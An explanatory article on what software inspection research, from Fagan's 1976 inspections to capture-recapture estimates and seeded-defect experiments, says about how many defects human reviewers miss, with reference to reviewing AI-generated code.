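# What software inspection research says about human review of AI-generated code and plans

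## What is a software inspection, and what counts as a defect found?

A software inspection is a formal review in which a small group of people reads a program, a design or a similar document to find its defects. A defect, also called a fault or a bug, is a place in a program, design or plan that makes it depart from what was required. Each inspector has an assigned role, prepares alone and then meets the others. Someone records every defect the group finds and later checks the repairs. Michael Fagan of IBM set out the procedure in 1976, and researchers have since measured what share of the defects such groups find and what share a single reader finds.

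AI systems now write code and plans, and organisations ask a person to review and approve them. That approval is worth little if the reviewer would have missed most of the defects. For about fifty years, software engineers have measured how many defects reviewers miss. In the older experiments, people read code written by other people, so applying the results to AI-generated work needs some justification.

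### From mistake to failure

Suppose a programmer has to write a function that adds up all the prices in a list:

```
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(prices) - 1:
        result = result + prices[i]
        i = i + 1
    return result
```

List positions start at 0, so the last of three prices is at position 2. The programmer remembers this and subtracts one from the length, but forgets that "less than" already stops the loop one short. This lapse in the programmer's thinking is the mistake. The defect is the faulty condition in the "while" line. The failure occurs when someone runs the function on the prices 3, 4 and 5 and gets 7 instead of 12.

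With the prices 3, 4 and 0, the function returns 7, which is correct. The defect is still there but latent, meaning that nobody has found it yet, and this input gives no reason to look for it. *1.2.3 Errors, Defects, and Failures*, a study text for software testers, notes that some defects need such specific inputs that they may rarely or never cause a failure.

The older papers use "error" for all three stages. In the international vocabulary that the toolmaker Squoring reproduces, an error is a human action. In the glossary reprinted in the Earth System Modeling Framework's *Appendix A*, it is a difference between the computed value and the correct one (7 versus 12). Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* uses the word for anything that makes the product malfunction or fall short of its specification, which is a defect.

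One mistake can also cause several defects, which complicates the counting. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 students look for 34 known faults in four small programs. One of the programs stores short lists of numbers and keeps a counter for the end of each list. The routine that creates an empty list sets the counter to 0, but four other routines treat a counter of 1 as empty, so they treat a list with one number as if it had none. Basili and Selby counted this as four of the program's seven faults. A reader who noticed the disagreement and reported it once could be credited with 14 percent of the faults or 57 percent, depending on the scorer.

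A count of errors found gives them all equal weight, whatever their importance. Fagan prints part of the record from a code inspection. One entry, classed as a major defect, is a routine that the program performs one time too few, much like the price loop. Other entries include an opening comment that needs expanding and a redundant check.

### Ways of looking for defects

In code reading, one person looks for defects in source code without running it. Basili and Selby taught their participants a method called stepwise abstraction. The reader works out what each of the smallest self-contained pieces of the program does, combines these into a description of the whole program, and compares that description with the specification, which states what the program should do. For the price function, the reader would write "adds every price except the last" and see that it differs from the specification,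 "adds every price". The reader then knows where the defect is, whereas a tester who sees a wrong total still has to find the cause.

In a walkthrough, the author leads colleagues through the material. Fagan contrasts this with inspection, where a trained moderator runs the meeting and later confirms the repairs, and the participants use checklists of common defects. He was arguing for his own method, and he concedes that walkthroughs vary so much from place to place that the comparison is not simple. Wiegers, in *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections*, objects that walkthroughs easily turn into a presentation by the author, when the point is for people less familiar with the code to try to understand it.

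In code review, today's less formal counterpart to inspection, colleagues comment on a proposed change before its author merges it into the shared program.

The formal standard from the engineers' professional association, IEEE (2008), defined five types of review and audit, including inspections and walkthroughs. IEEE moved it to inactive status in 2019. To count as systematic under the standard, a review needs a team, documented results and a documented procedure, so one person reading alone does not qualify. According to O'Reilly's *4.4 PARTICIPATE IN REVIEWS*, a textbook section, the kinds of review differ clearly in theory, but people often carry them out in much the same way, so it is worth checking what participants actually did when a study reports a result for "inspections".

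Static analysis uses a tool, rather than a human reader, to examine code without running it. Such a tool is good at finding patterns that are suspect in any program, such as a variable that is never used. It is unlikely to flag the price function, because leaving one price out of the total is wrong only because it violates the specification.

Testing, by contrast, runs the program. In functional testing, the tester builds the tests from the specification and need not see the code. Two common techniques are to divide the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, and to try values at the edges of those classes. A list with a single price is an obvious edge case, and it exposes the defect here because the function returns 0. In structural testing, the tester builds the tests from the code to execute its statements. The prices 3, 4 and 0 execute every statement in the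 function and produce the right answer, so a tester could report complete coverage without finding the defect. Basili and Selby's testers executed 97 percent of the statements on average, and coverage showed no correlation with the number of faults they found. Nearly all the testers were close to the maximum, so there was little variation to correlate, but high coverage clearly did not mean that a tester had found most of the faults.

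Testing finds a defect only if the faulty statement runs, the input produces a visible failure, and a person notices and reports that failure. In Basili and Selby's experiments, the participants' own tests made 68 percent of the faults visible in the output, and the participants reported about 70 percent of the visible ones. One program printed an error message that read "word to long". Roughly three-quarters of the people who tested that program had the misspelling in their output and did not report it, perhaps because it seemed too trivial to write down.

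### Missing and wrong

Basili and Selby divided their 34 faults into 24 of commission and 10 of omission. A fault of commission is existing code that is incorrect, such as a plus sign where there should be a minus, or the condition in the price loop. A fault of omission is something the programmer forgot to include. For instance, their bibliography program never checks that each record in its master file has a unique key. No line of that program is wrong, so a reader who only checks whether each line is correct can miss the fault.

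Omissions are hard to find with any method that starts from the code, because tests designed to execute the existing statements give testers no reason to try a case the programmer forgot. Among the participants who used structural testing, 44 percent found no omission faults in programs that contained some. On average, structural testers found 39 percent of the omissions, compared with about 56 percent for code readers and 61 percent for functional testers. The code readers and functional testers had the specification from the start, while the structural testers received it only after they had finished running their tests.

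Fagan's inspectors used a similar scheme with a third category, and marked each defect as missing, wrong or extra. In the design and code inspections of one program at the insurer Aetna, most of the logic errors found were omissions rather than incorrect designs. Some defects could fit more than one category. Fagan's sample record lists a design's failure to allow for a period in a surname as "wrong", though it sounds like an omission. Basili and Selby likewise admit that another analyst could have sorted the faults in their study differently.

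### Detection rate and its substitutes

The detection rate is the percentage of the defects present that are found. If a program has ten defects and a reviewer finds four, the detection rate is 40 percent. Fagan calls this "error detection efficiency", but Basili and Selby use "fault detection rate" to mean faults found per hour.

Many projects track quantities that are easier to collect than the detection rate, such as defects found per hour, defects found per thousand lines of code (KLOC), or the number of comments. These can differ widely from the detection rate. In an invented example, three reviewers each read a program of 1,000 lines.

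| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Hours spent | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Comments written | 40 | 16 | 20 |
| Defects found | 4 | 14 | 15 |
| Defects found per hour | 8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Defects found per KLOC | 4 | 14 | 15 |
| **Detection rate** | **20%** | **70%** | **25%** |

Reviewer A wrote the most comments and found the most defects per hour, but missed 16 of the 20 defects. Reviewer C found the most defects per KLOC, but only because the program had so many that even a poor reading turned up plenty, and 45 remain. Reviewer B wrote the fewest comments and was the slowest, but was the only one who found most of the defects.

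Counting defects found per hour favors reviewers who stop early, since the easy defects tend to come first. Something close to this happened in Basili and Selby's first group of students. When they used structural testing, they spent about an hour less than with the other methods and found 13 percentage points fewer of the faults, but the methods did not differ statistically in faults found per hour. Among the professionals, the most experienced found 5.0 faults per program and the least experienced found 3.9, again with no statistical difference per hour.

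The number of defects found per thousand lines of code (KLOC) depends on both how many defects the code had and how well inspectors read it. Fagan used the figure to identify error-prone parts of a system. In his example, inspectors found 4 errors in the 128 lines of a module called Echo, or 31 per KLOC, and 3 errors in the 195 lines of another called Delta, or 15 per KLOC. Echo appears twice as error-prone, and Fagan says this ranking holds if the detection rate was fairly constant from one inspection to the next. But if inspectors had caught 80 percent of the errors in Echo and 25 percent of those in Delta, Echo would have started with 5 errors, or 39 per KLOC, and Delta with 12, or 62 per KLOC, making Delta the more error-prone module.

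Comments correspond even less closely to defects. Wiegers's group recorded defects separately from "issues", which were questions, requests for clarification and points of style. He writes that he suspects reviewers missed real errors when a record consists mostly of style points. Some comments are also false alarms, reports of a defect where there is none. False alarms don't lower the detection rate, so a reviewer who objected to every line would score 100 percent without helping anyone. The rate is more informative when reported with the number of false alarms.

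Reviewers' own estimates of how many defects they found aren't reliable either. After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professionals what percentage of the faults they thought they had uncovered. Across reading and testing, they estimated 75 percent on average but had found 50 percent.

The detection rate is hard to use everywhere because its denominator is the total number of defects in a program, which nobody knows in ordinary work. Researchers have therefore had to plant defects in advance or count the ones that turn up later.

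## How can anyone know how many defects a review missed?

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need the total number of defects in the program, which they can get in three ways. They can seed the program by deliberately adding defects and keeping a list of them. They can put back real defects that developers recorded while building the program. Or they can leave the program unchanged and count the defects that surface later, in testing or in use. Each method gets the total wrong in a different way, so the same review of the same program could produce quite different detection rates.

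### Three kinds of total

With seeding, the researcher knows exactly which defects are on the list, but the resulting rate describes how well people find seeded defects. That rate is too high if seeded defects are easier to spot than the program's own, and too low if they are harder. The program usually has unlisted defects too, and a reviewer who reports one gets no credit and may be marked as raising a false alarm. The teaching page *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* also repeats a warning from SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, that people who insert faults may leave them in the program.

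Putting back real defects ensures that the defects are realistic. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used documents of this kind from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Some of the documents specified software for satellite ground stations, and their 15 to 18 known defects had been found in later stages of development. Such a list leaves out the defects that nobody found, which are probably the hardest to find, so the detection rate tends to come out too high.

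The list of known defects also depends on how people found them. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected real faults from the histories of five open-source Java programs. They started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and ended with 357 faults, after dropping cases that would not compile, that no existing test could reproduce, or that they could not separate from unrelated changes. A fault that no existing test exposed therefore could not enter the collection.

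Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, built a similar list at Airbnb from the company's own vulnerabilities, which are defects an attacker can exploit. They took the code from just before each repair, when the vulnerability must still have been there, and checked that it was gone just after. Outsiders who earn rewards for finding vulnerabilities, hired security testers and the company's engineers had reported a disproportionate number of authorisation failures, where the software lets someone do something they have no permission to do. A reviewer who was good at finding these would do well on the raw list, so the researchers split it into authorisation and other vulnerabilities and sampled from both. They concede that the right mix is partly a matter of judgement.

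Counting the defects that surface later doesn't require altering the program, but the total keeps growing. Suppose a review finds 40 defects and testing finds another 10 before release. The review's detection rate is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. If users report 30 more over the next two years, the rate drops to 40 out of 80, or 50 percent. Fagan's often-quoted 82 percent is a rate of this kind. The total may never be final. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri mention an AI system, Big Sleep, that found a previously unknown vulnerability in widely used software in 2024. Defects that never cause a noticeable failure aren't counted at all, which also makes the rate too high. Programmers introduce new defects after a review, often while repairing old ones, and counting these as defects the review missed makes the rate too low.

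### Estimating the total from seeded defects

Harlan Mills proposed in 1972 that seeded defects could also show how many real ones a program contains. He had testing in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for a review. Call the number of seeded defects S and the number of those that the reviewer finds s. Call the unknown number of real defects N and the number of those found n. If the reviewer is as likely to find a real defect as a seeded one, the two shares should be about equal:

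n / N = s / S, and therefore N = n × S / s

Suppose a researcher seeds a program with 20 defects, and a reviewer finds 12 of them along with 30 real ones. The reviewer found 60 percent of the seeded defects, so the 30 real ones should be about 60 percent of all the real ones. That gives an estimate of 30 × 20 / 12 = 50 real defects, so the reviewer missed about 20 of them.

With only 20 seeded defects, chance affects the estimate a good deal. If the same reviewer had found 10 of them instead of 12, the estimate would have been 60 real defects, and with 14 it would have been 43. Seeding more defects makes the estimate more stable, but someone then has to remove more of them.

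A more serious problem is that the estimate is correct only if real and seeded defects are equally easy to find. Suppose a reviewer is half as likely to find a real defect as a seeded one. A reviewer who finds 60 percent of the seeded defects then finds only 30 percent of the real ones. The 30 real defects found are 30 percent of 100, so the review missed 70. In general, if the chance of finding a real defect is r times the chance of finding a seeded one, the estimate becomes N = n × S / (r × s).

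| Chance of finding a real defect, compared with a seeded one | Real defects in the program | Real defects left |
|---|---|---|
| One and a half times | about 33 | about 3 |
| The same | 50 | 20 |
| Half | 100 | 70 |
| A quarter | 200 | 170 |

The reviewer reports the same result in all four cases, 12 seeded defects and 30 real ones. That result can't show whether 3 defects remain or 170, so r has to come from another source. According to Briand and colleagues, John Musa and his co-authors argued in 1984 that seeded defects are much easier to find than real ones, which would put most projects in the lower half of the table.

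### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Capture-recapture doesn't require seeded defects. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some deer, mark them, release them, and catch a second batch another day. If half of the second batch are marked, then the marked deer are probably about half of the herd. In 1973 Basin applied the idea to software, using two testers. The defects that the first tester finds correspond to the marked deer.

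Suppose reviewer A finds 24 defects, reviewer B finds 20, and 12 defects appear on both lists. B found 12 of A's 24, which is half. If B did equally well on the defects that A missed, then B found half of everything, and B's 20 defects are half of 40. As a formula:

N = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40

Together the two reviewers found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different defects, which leaves about 8 that neither found.

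The two reviewers can differ in skill, but they have to work separately, because comparing notes increases the overlap between their lists and lowers the estimate. If A concentrates on calculations and B on error messages, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high. The result also depends on the person who decides whether two reports describe the same defect. If that person recognises only 10 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 40 to 48. In the NASA experiments, one defect could show up in several places in a document, so two people merged the duplicates in the inspectors' lists by hand.

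Defects that differ in difficulty are harder to deal with, and they make the estimate too low. For example, two reviewers might check a program with 50 defects, 25 easy and 25 hard. Each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of finding each easy defect and a 20 percent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each finds 20 easy defects and 5 hard ones, 25 in all. They have 16 easy defects in common (80 percent of 20) but only 1 hard one (20 percent of 5). The formula gives 25 × 25 / 17, or about 37 defects. The reviewers have found 33 different defects, so they would conclude that about 4 remain when there are 17.

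The easy defects cause this, because both reviewers find them and so the overlap looks impressive. Let p be the chance that a reviewer finds a particular defect. The number that one reviewer finds depends on the average of p, while the overlap depends on the average of p². That second average exceeds the square of the first by the variance of p, which measures how much p differs from defect to defect. If m is the average and v the variance, two equally able reviewers will on average arrive at roughly

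estimate = true number × m² / (m² + v)

In the example, m is 0.5 and v is 0.09, so the estimate is about 74 percent of the true number. The estimate is correct only when v is zero, meaning that all defects are equally easy to find.

### How the estimates did in inspections

Eick and colleagues introduced capture-recapture to software inspections in 1992. They were working with real design documents whose true number of defects was unknown, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but it is hard to know how reliable their judgment was. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study greatly overestimated their own detection rates. But Briand and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which inspectors' estimates of their own effectiveness had a median error of zero, though individual errors could still have been large if about as many inspectors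 guessed too high as too low.

Properly checking an estimate of missed defects requires documents with a known number of defects. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had inspectors read a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes rather than a program. They concluded that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because real inspections don't meet its conditions. Sorting the mistakes by how many inspectors had found each one improved the estimates, but one way of sorting still gave results that were too low, and another gave results that were too high.

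Briand and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, on eight versions of the requirements documents from the NASA experiments. Each version contained 15 to 29 known defects, and six to eight professional inspectors had read it separately. Briand and colleagues used these records to form every possible team of two or more inspectors (six people make 20 different teams of three). They applied six estimation methods to each team's findings and compared each estimate with the known number of defects.

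Most of the estimates were too low. For teams of two or three, none of the six methods met Briand and colleagues' standard, which was a typical error of at most 20 percent and no wild results. One estimate for a team of three was fifteen times the true number. With four or more inspectors, the best methods were those that allow for some defects being harder to find than others, and the researchers recommended one called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the number of different defects found and adds a fraction of those that only one reviewer found: half for two reviewers, two-thirds for three. In the example with 50 defects, 16 of the 33 found appear on only one list, so the jackknife gives 33 + 8 = 41, which is closer than 37 but still too low. For NASA's teams of three, its median error was an underestimate of 27 percent.

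The methods' true errors may be even larger, because the known defects in the satellite documents were only the ones that later development had exposed. Any defects that nobody noticed would raise the true totals.

Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the first decade of this work in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that there was too little experience of using the estimates in actual projects. Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, called the existing estimates "far too unreliable", though he was introducing a method of his own. The requirement of four inspectors is a serious obstacle for ordinary code review, because a single reviewer leaves no overlap to count and two reviewers fall in the range where the methods did worst.

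The estimates are usually too low, so a high estimate of the remaining defects is a good reason to inspect again, but a low one is poor evidence that the document is free of defects.

### Do seeded defects resemble real ones?

Most controlled experiments on reviewing rely on a list of defects that somebody put into the program, so the value of r in Mills's formula matters to all of them. Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested the idea directly with 17 Pascal programs that programmers had written independently to do the same job. They made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each version ran on average before it failed.

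Some seeded errors caused failures quickly and others took a very long time, and the programs' own errors varied in the same way. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, a summary of the experiment, treats this as evidence that seeded and natural errors are about equally hard to find. This is weak evidence, since two groups can both vary widely and still have different averages. The experiment also contradicted two other assumptions. Errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and a seeded error occasionally corrected a natural one. For example, a researcher seeding an error in the price function from the previous section might delete the "- 1" from its loop condition, which would make the function correct.

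Later work used mutants instead of faults seeded by hand. A mutant is a copy of a program in which a tool has made one small change according to a fixed rule, such as swapping a plus for a minus, changing a constant, reversing a condition or deleting a statement. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults and with hand-seeded faults. The real faults were 38 that developers had corrected in Space, a European Space Agency program of about 5,900 lines. The hand-seeded faults were in seven much smaller programs. For each program, Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and recorded the share of faults and the share of mutants that each set caught.

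In Space, the test sets caught an average of 75 percent of the mutants and 77 percent of the real faults. In the other seven programs, the share of mutants caught was on average 22 percentage points higher than the share of hand-seeded faults caught. A single test caught a given real fault in Space about 14 percent of the time and a given hand-seeded fault about 3.5 percent of the time. So here the hand-seeded faults were harder to catch than the real ones, the opposite of what Musa had argued.

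This happened because the researchers who prepared the seven programs had thrown out 38 percent of the proposed faults for being caught by too many tests, and another 18 percent for being too hard to catch. The experimenter therefore largely decides how hard hand-seeded defects are to find, and a detection rate for them can't be interpreted without knowing how the experimenter chose them. The good match for mutants was based on a single program, and Andrews and colleagues asked for others to repeat the comparison.

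Just and colleagues did so on a larger scale, with their 357 real faults and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took the developers' tests from before anyone knew about it and added the test that exposes it. For 73 percent of the faults, the new test also caught mutants that the old tests had missed, which meant that at least one mutant could stand in for the real fault. They judged that 32 of the other 95 faults would need better or additional rules for making mutants. One of these was a line that searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. They could think of no suitable rule for the remaining 63.

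Mutants and real faults also differ in how often they stay hidden. A later step can cancel out the wrong value a defect produces, as when a number has the wrong sign and the next line squares it. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults* (2020) reports that, within small units of code, this almost never happened with real faults but happened much more often with mutants.

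All these comparisons used running programs. A test detects a defect through the program's output, while a reader must find it from the text alone, so a defect can be much harder to find one way than the other. A reversed condition in code that seldom runs may pass thousands of tests and still be obvious to someone who reads the line.

One experiment did have people read code that contained both seeded and natural defects. Students had two hours to find defects in event-driven Java software, which responds to events such as mouse clicks and can handle several at once. Some read the code and others used functional testing. In a repeat of the experiment with more experienced students, the testers found many defects that had been in the software before the researchers seeded it. The readers found none of these, although they did about as well as the testers overall. The seeded defects may have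 been easier to spot on the page, or the natural ones may have arisen from the timing of events, which is easier to notice when the program runs. Nobody knew how many natural defects there were, so the experiment gives no value for r. But if the researchers had counted only the seeded defects, they would have rated reading and testing about equal and missed the large difference in how many natural defects each found.

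### Defects seeded by language models

Language models can now do the seeding. Meta's ACH system, which Foster and colleagues described in 2025, inserts faults into the company's production code and then generates tests that catch them, so that tests are ready if a programmer later makes a similar mistake. A fault can serve that purpose whether or not a human reviewer would have noticed it, so ACH's success at producing tests provides little evidence of how often reviewers detect defects.

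A model is not limited to a short list of rules. It can call the wrong library function or subtly change a method of calculation, so it might produce some of the faults for which Just and colleagues could find no rule. It is less certain that the faults it produces resemble the defects in a particular company's code. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri object that benchmarks built from artificially generated vulnerabilities, or from public lists of known ones, leave out the problems that dominate any one company's code, such as misuse of its internal libraries, so they tested AI reviewers on Airbnb's recorded vulnerabilities. In one of their two tests, the AI reviewer gets the change that introduced a vulnerability and the surrounding code as it stood when the change was merged. But they had to leave out of this test any vulnerability that arose from several changes together, and these may well be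 among the hardest for any reviewer to find.

A seeded defect can look realistic and still be easier or harder to find than a natural one. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give people code that contains both model-seeded defects and recorded real ones, without saying which is which, and compare the two detection rates. The ratio between the rates is r in Mills's formula, and it can't be calculated from a reviewer's record.

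## Did the first formal inspections find more than 80 percent of defects?

In 1976, Fagan reported that inspections found 82 percent of all the errors known after six months of use in one business program, and about two-thirds of the errors in one piece of systems software. Each figure combines the results of a design inspection and a later code inspection, so neither shows what share of defects people find when they read finished code once.

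### The 1976 procedure

Fagan recommended a team of four. The moderator ran the inspection and was a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project, with brief training in the role. The designer produced the design, the coder turned it into code, and the tester tested the result. If one person did several of these jobs, programmers from similar projects filled the remaining places on the team.

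The design inspection took place when each statement in the design was detailed enough to become three to ten instructions of code. The code inspection took place when the code first compiled cleanly, before the programmers tested it. Each inspection had five steps:

1. In the overview, the designer explains the design to the whole team. A code inspection can skip this step.
2. In preparation, each member studies the material alone, along with checklists and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections found most often.
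3. In the meeting, a reader paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. When someone notices an error, the moderator records its type and severity, and the team moves on without hunting for a solution.
4. In rework, the designer or coder corrects the errors.
5. In follow-up, the moderator checks that every correction is in place. If rework changed more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

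Suppose a team inspects the price function from the first section. The reader paraphrases the loop as "add each price, stopping one before the end", and the tester asks what happens to the last price. The moderator records a major logic error in the category "wrong", and the reader goes on to the next line.

Fagan observed that most teams became worse at finding errors after two hours and recovered after doing something else. He therefore limited meetings to two hours and allowed two a day. At the speeds he recommended, a team of four needed up to about 100 person-hours to inspect a thousand lines of systems code. He also reported that inspectors found far fewer errors while preparing than in the meeting, although later researchers questioned whether meetings add much.

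IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a manual for managers considering the method, says the author should not be the reader because the author's interpretation could hide an error.

### One program at Aetna

The 82 percent figure comes from a COBOL program that two programmers at Aetna wrote in 1975. The program had 4,439 statements, not counting comments, and three to five people took part in the inspections. Fagan gives the number of errors per thousand statements, which is enough to estimate the total for the program.

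| Stage | Errors found per thousand statements | Errors found in the program (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Design and code inspections | 38 | 169 |
| Unit testing and preparation for acceptance testing | 8 | 35 |
| Acceptance testing | 0 | 0 |
| First six months of use | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **46** | **204** |

In unit testing, programmers try out each part of the program separately. In acceptance testing, the future users check that the finished program does what they asked for.

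If the program contained another 50 undiscovered errors, the inspections would have found 169 out of 254, and the detection rate would drop from 82 percent to about 66 percent. With about 134 undiscovered errors, the rate would be 50 percent.

Fifty undiscovered errors would be more than all the testing at Aetna found, which seems like a lot for a program that then ran for six months without trouble. But the testers in Basili and Selby's experiments reported slightly less than half of the errors. If Aetna's testers did about as well, they missed nearly 40, and the inspections found around 70 percent of the total. The six months without trouble suggest that the inspections found more than that, unless users kept to a narrow range of inputs that rarely triggered the remaining errors.

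Fagan's figure also has no control group, because nobody developed the same program without inspections. Testing might have found many of the 169 errors anyway, only later. Aetna estimated that the work would normally take 62 programmer days, and the team finished in 46.5. That is evidence that inspections saved time, but it is weak evidence of how many errors they missed.

Fagan also doesn't give a separate rate for the code inspection, which is the part most like reviewing finished code. If the design inspection found 100 of the 169 errors, 104 were left, including those testers found later, and the code inspection found 69 of them, or 66 percent. If the design inspection found 130, the code inspection found 39 of the 74 left, or 53 percent. Both rates assume that all the errors testers found later were already in the code when the inspectors read it.

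### Systems software and the 93 percent figure

Fagan's other case comes from systems programming, which produces software such as operating systems. The two inspections together found about two-thirds of all errors reported during development, and Fagan notes that each alone must have found less. The total excludes any errors that users found later.

Later accounts of inspection often give a higher figure, 93 percent. It probably comes from a pilot project that IBM describes in an appendix to the 1978 manual. A team of five developed the Parts Returns System, 6,271 lines of code that tracked parts the company's engineers took out or returned. Inspections found 136 major errors and 313 minor ones. Unit testing then found 41 errors, and system testing, which exercises the whole program, found 11. No errors were found in the first six months of use.

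These counts produce very different detection rates, depending on what goes into the calculation.

| Errors included | Found by inspection | Found later | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors | 136 | 52 | 72% |
| Major errors, ignoring unit testing | 136 | 11 | 93% |
| Major and minor errors | 449 | 52 | 90% |
| Major errors, code inspections only | 94 | 52 | 64% |

The 93 percent figure leaves out the 41 errors found in unit testing. The programmers did this testing after the inspections, so the inspectors had presumably missed most of those errors, though some people might regard unit testing as part of writing the code.

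Counting minor errors raises the rate for a different reason. Inspectors can record an unclear comment or a redundant check, but tests rarely expose these, so counting them mostly raises the inspectors' total. Fagan's table for Aetna doesn't separate major errors from minor ones, so the 82 percent may be too high.

The last row of the table comes closest to measuring a review of finished code. Its 64 percent rate is still respectable, but it took a group of about four people who had prepared separately, and most of them already knew the design.

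### Comparisons with walkthroughs

IBM also compared inspections with the walkthroughs that its programmers had been using. Three designers and 13 programmers developed part of an operating system with inspections, and IBM chose a similar part whose developers had used walkthroughs. Between unit testing and system testing, equivalent tests found 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines of code in the inspected part than in the other part.

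This comparison includes something like a control group, but it doesn't give a detection rate. If both parts started with the same number of errors per thousand lines, the inspections left 62 errors for every 100 that the walkthroughs left. The inspections' detection rate then depends on how good the walkthroughs were:

inspection rate = 1 − 0.62 × (1 − walkthrough rate)

The inspections found about 50 percent of the errors if the walkthroughs found 20 percent, and about 81 percent if the walkthroughs found 70 percent.

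People may work harder when they know that someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). To check for this, Fagan picked another piece of work at random after inspections had become routine. The first sample had shown a 23 percent gain in coding productivity, and the second showed 22 percent, so the novelty of the experiment probably didn't cause the gain.

IBM also compared the Parts Returns System with a well-regarded project of 10,000 statements that had used walkthroughs. System testing and the first installation revealed 8.7 errors per thousand lines in that project and 1.76 in the Parts Returns System, about 80 percent fewer. According to the manual, readers can expect a similar improvement without extra staff.

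One project on each side is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since the earlier comparison of the same two methods found a difference of 38 percent. The programmers' skill or the difficulty of the programs could explain much of either result. Pilot projects are also a favorable sample, because the manual advises managers to try inspections first on a project that is going smoothly and under no unusual time pressure. A rushed team might skip the preparation that the method depends on. Fagan himself warned that IBM's operating-system results could not represent every situation.

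### Reports from other companies

Other organisations later used inspections on a much larger scale. *Experience with Inspection in Ultralarge-Scale Developments* (Russell, 1991) reported on the inspection of 2.5 million lines of code at Bell-Northern Research, a telecommunications company. It concluded that inspection was still one of the most efficient ways to remove defects. According to *An hour of inspection saves 30 hours of maintenance*, IfSQ's summary of the study, each hour of inspection avoided an average of 33 hours of maintenance.

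Doolan (1992) calculated a similar ratio at Shell Research in *Experience with Fagan's Inspection Method*, with nearly 30 hours saved for each hour spent on inspection. His group inspected 11 specifications for geophysical software, about 500 pages in all. He assumed that every major defect would have led to a fault report from a user, and that a fault report took one person a week to resolve. He counted each of the most serious defects as ten major ones, and 25 minor defects as one major one.

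For one of the specifications, the inspectors spent 306 hours and recorded 2 very serious defects, 85 major ones and 50 minor ones. On Doolan's assumptions, these defects would have led to 85 + 20 + 2 = 107 fault reports. Resolving them at 40 hours each would have taken 4,280 hours, 14 times as long as the inspection.

Programmers would surely have caught some of these defects before release, and Doolan expected them to catch the most serious ones. Even if his estimate is several times too high, the inspections were worthwhile. But the calculation includes only the defects that the inspectors found, so the ratio would be the same whether they missed ten others or a thousand.

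High percentages nevertheless became part of the method's reputation. A column in Communications of the ACM states that inspections can find "fully 90%" of software errors before the first test, citing "plenty of studies" without naming one. It also mentions two studies in which a single inspector found 26 and 33 percent of the errors. These figures needn't contradict each other, since several people inspecting both a design and its code will find more errors than one person reading once. But readers could easily mistake the 90 percent, which describes what a whole program of inspections might achieve, for the result of a single review.

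The case study *Can using Fagan Inspections improve the quality of specification in 2011?* reports that, according to the literature, inspections reduce defects by 60 to 90 percent. It also describes the method as obsolete in the software industry, although NASA still publishes guidance on formal inspections.

### Preventing defects

Supporters of inspection can reply that a detection rate doesn't measure all of its benefits. *A History of Software Inspections* (Fagan, 2002) describes the method's aims as removing defects from the product and removing their causes from the development process. Programmers see which errors they tend to make and learn to avoid them.

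A detection rate doesn't measure how many defects inspections prevent. Suppose inspectors find 80 percent of the defects in a program that has 40 per thousand lines, which leaves 8. If the programmers learn from the inspection and their next program has only 20 per thousand lines, the same detection rate leaves 4. The rate could fall while the software improves, if programmers learn to avoid the obvious errors but keep making the subtle ones. Prevention also complicates the comparisons with walkthroughs, because the inspected programs may have contained fewer errors to begin with.

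The Parts Returns System offers some evidence of learning. IBM plotted the errors that inspectors found per thousand lines of each person's work, and the rate fell over several weeks. People who submitted only one piece of work near the end also had low error rates, perhaps because they had learned from inspecting colleagues' work.

A declining count could also mean that the inspectors had become careless. If so, later programs should have reached unit testing with more errors. IBM checked this and found that the number of errors per thousand lines at that stage stayed about the same or fell slightly. That supports the idea that the programmers were improving, though the team was small and the later programs may have been easier to write.

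This kind of feedback depends on people being willing to have their errors recorded. Fagan therefore insisted that managers never use inspection results to evaluate programmers, and NASA gives the same advice.

Fagan also replied, in 2002, that organisations with disappointing results had carried out the process incompletely or incorrectly. This is plausible, since a team that skips preparation or follow-up isn't testing his method. But the explanation is hard to evaluate if people judge whether an inspection was done properly only after seeing its results. Fagan wrote that he had developed "Effectiveness Factors" for rating the quality of an inspection, but had disclosed them only to clients who took his company's training course. Without published criteria, other researchers couldn't tell whether a low detection rate was due to the method or only to how people had used it.

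## How many defects does a single reader find in controlled experiments?

In controlled experiments, one person reading a short program finds about half of its defects on average, but individual results range from none to all. Fagan's 82 percent was for teams that inspected both a design and its code.

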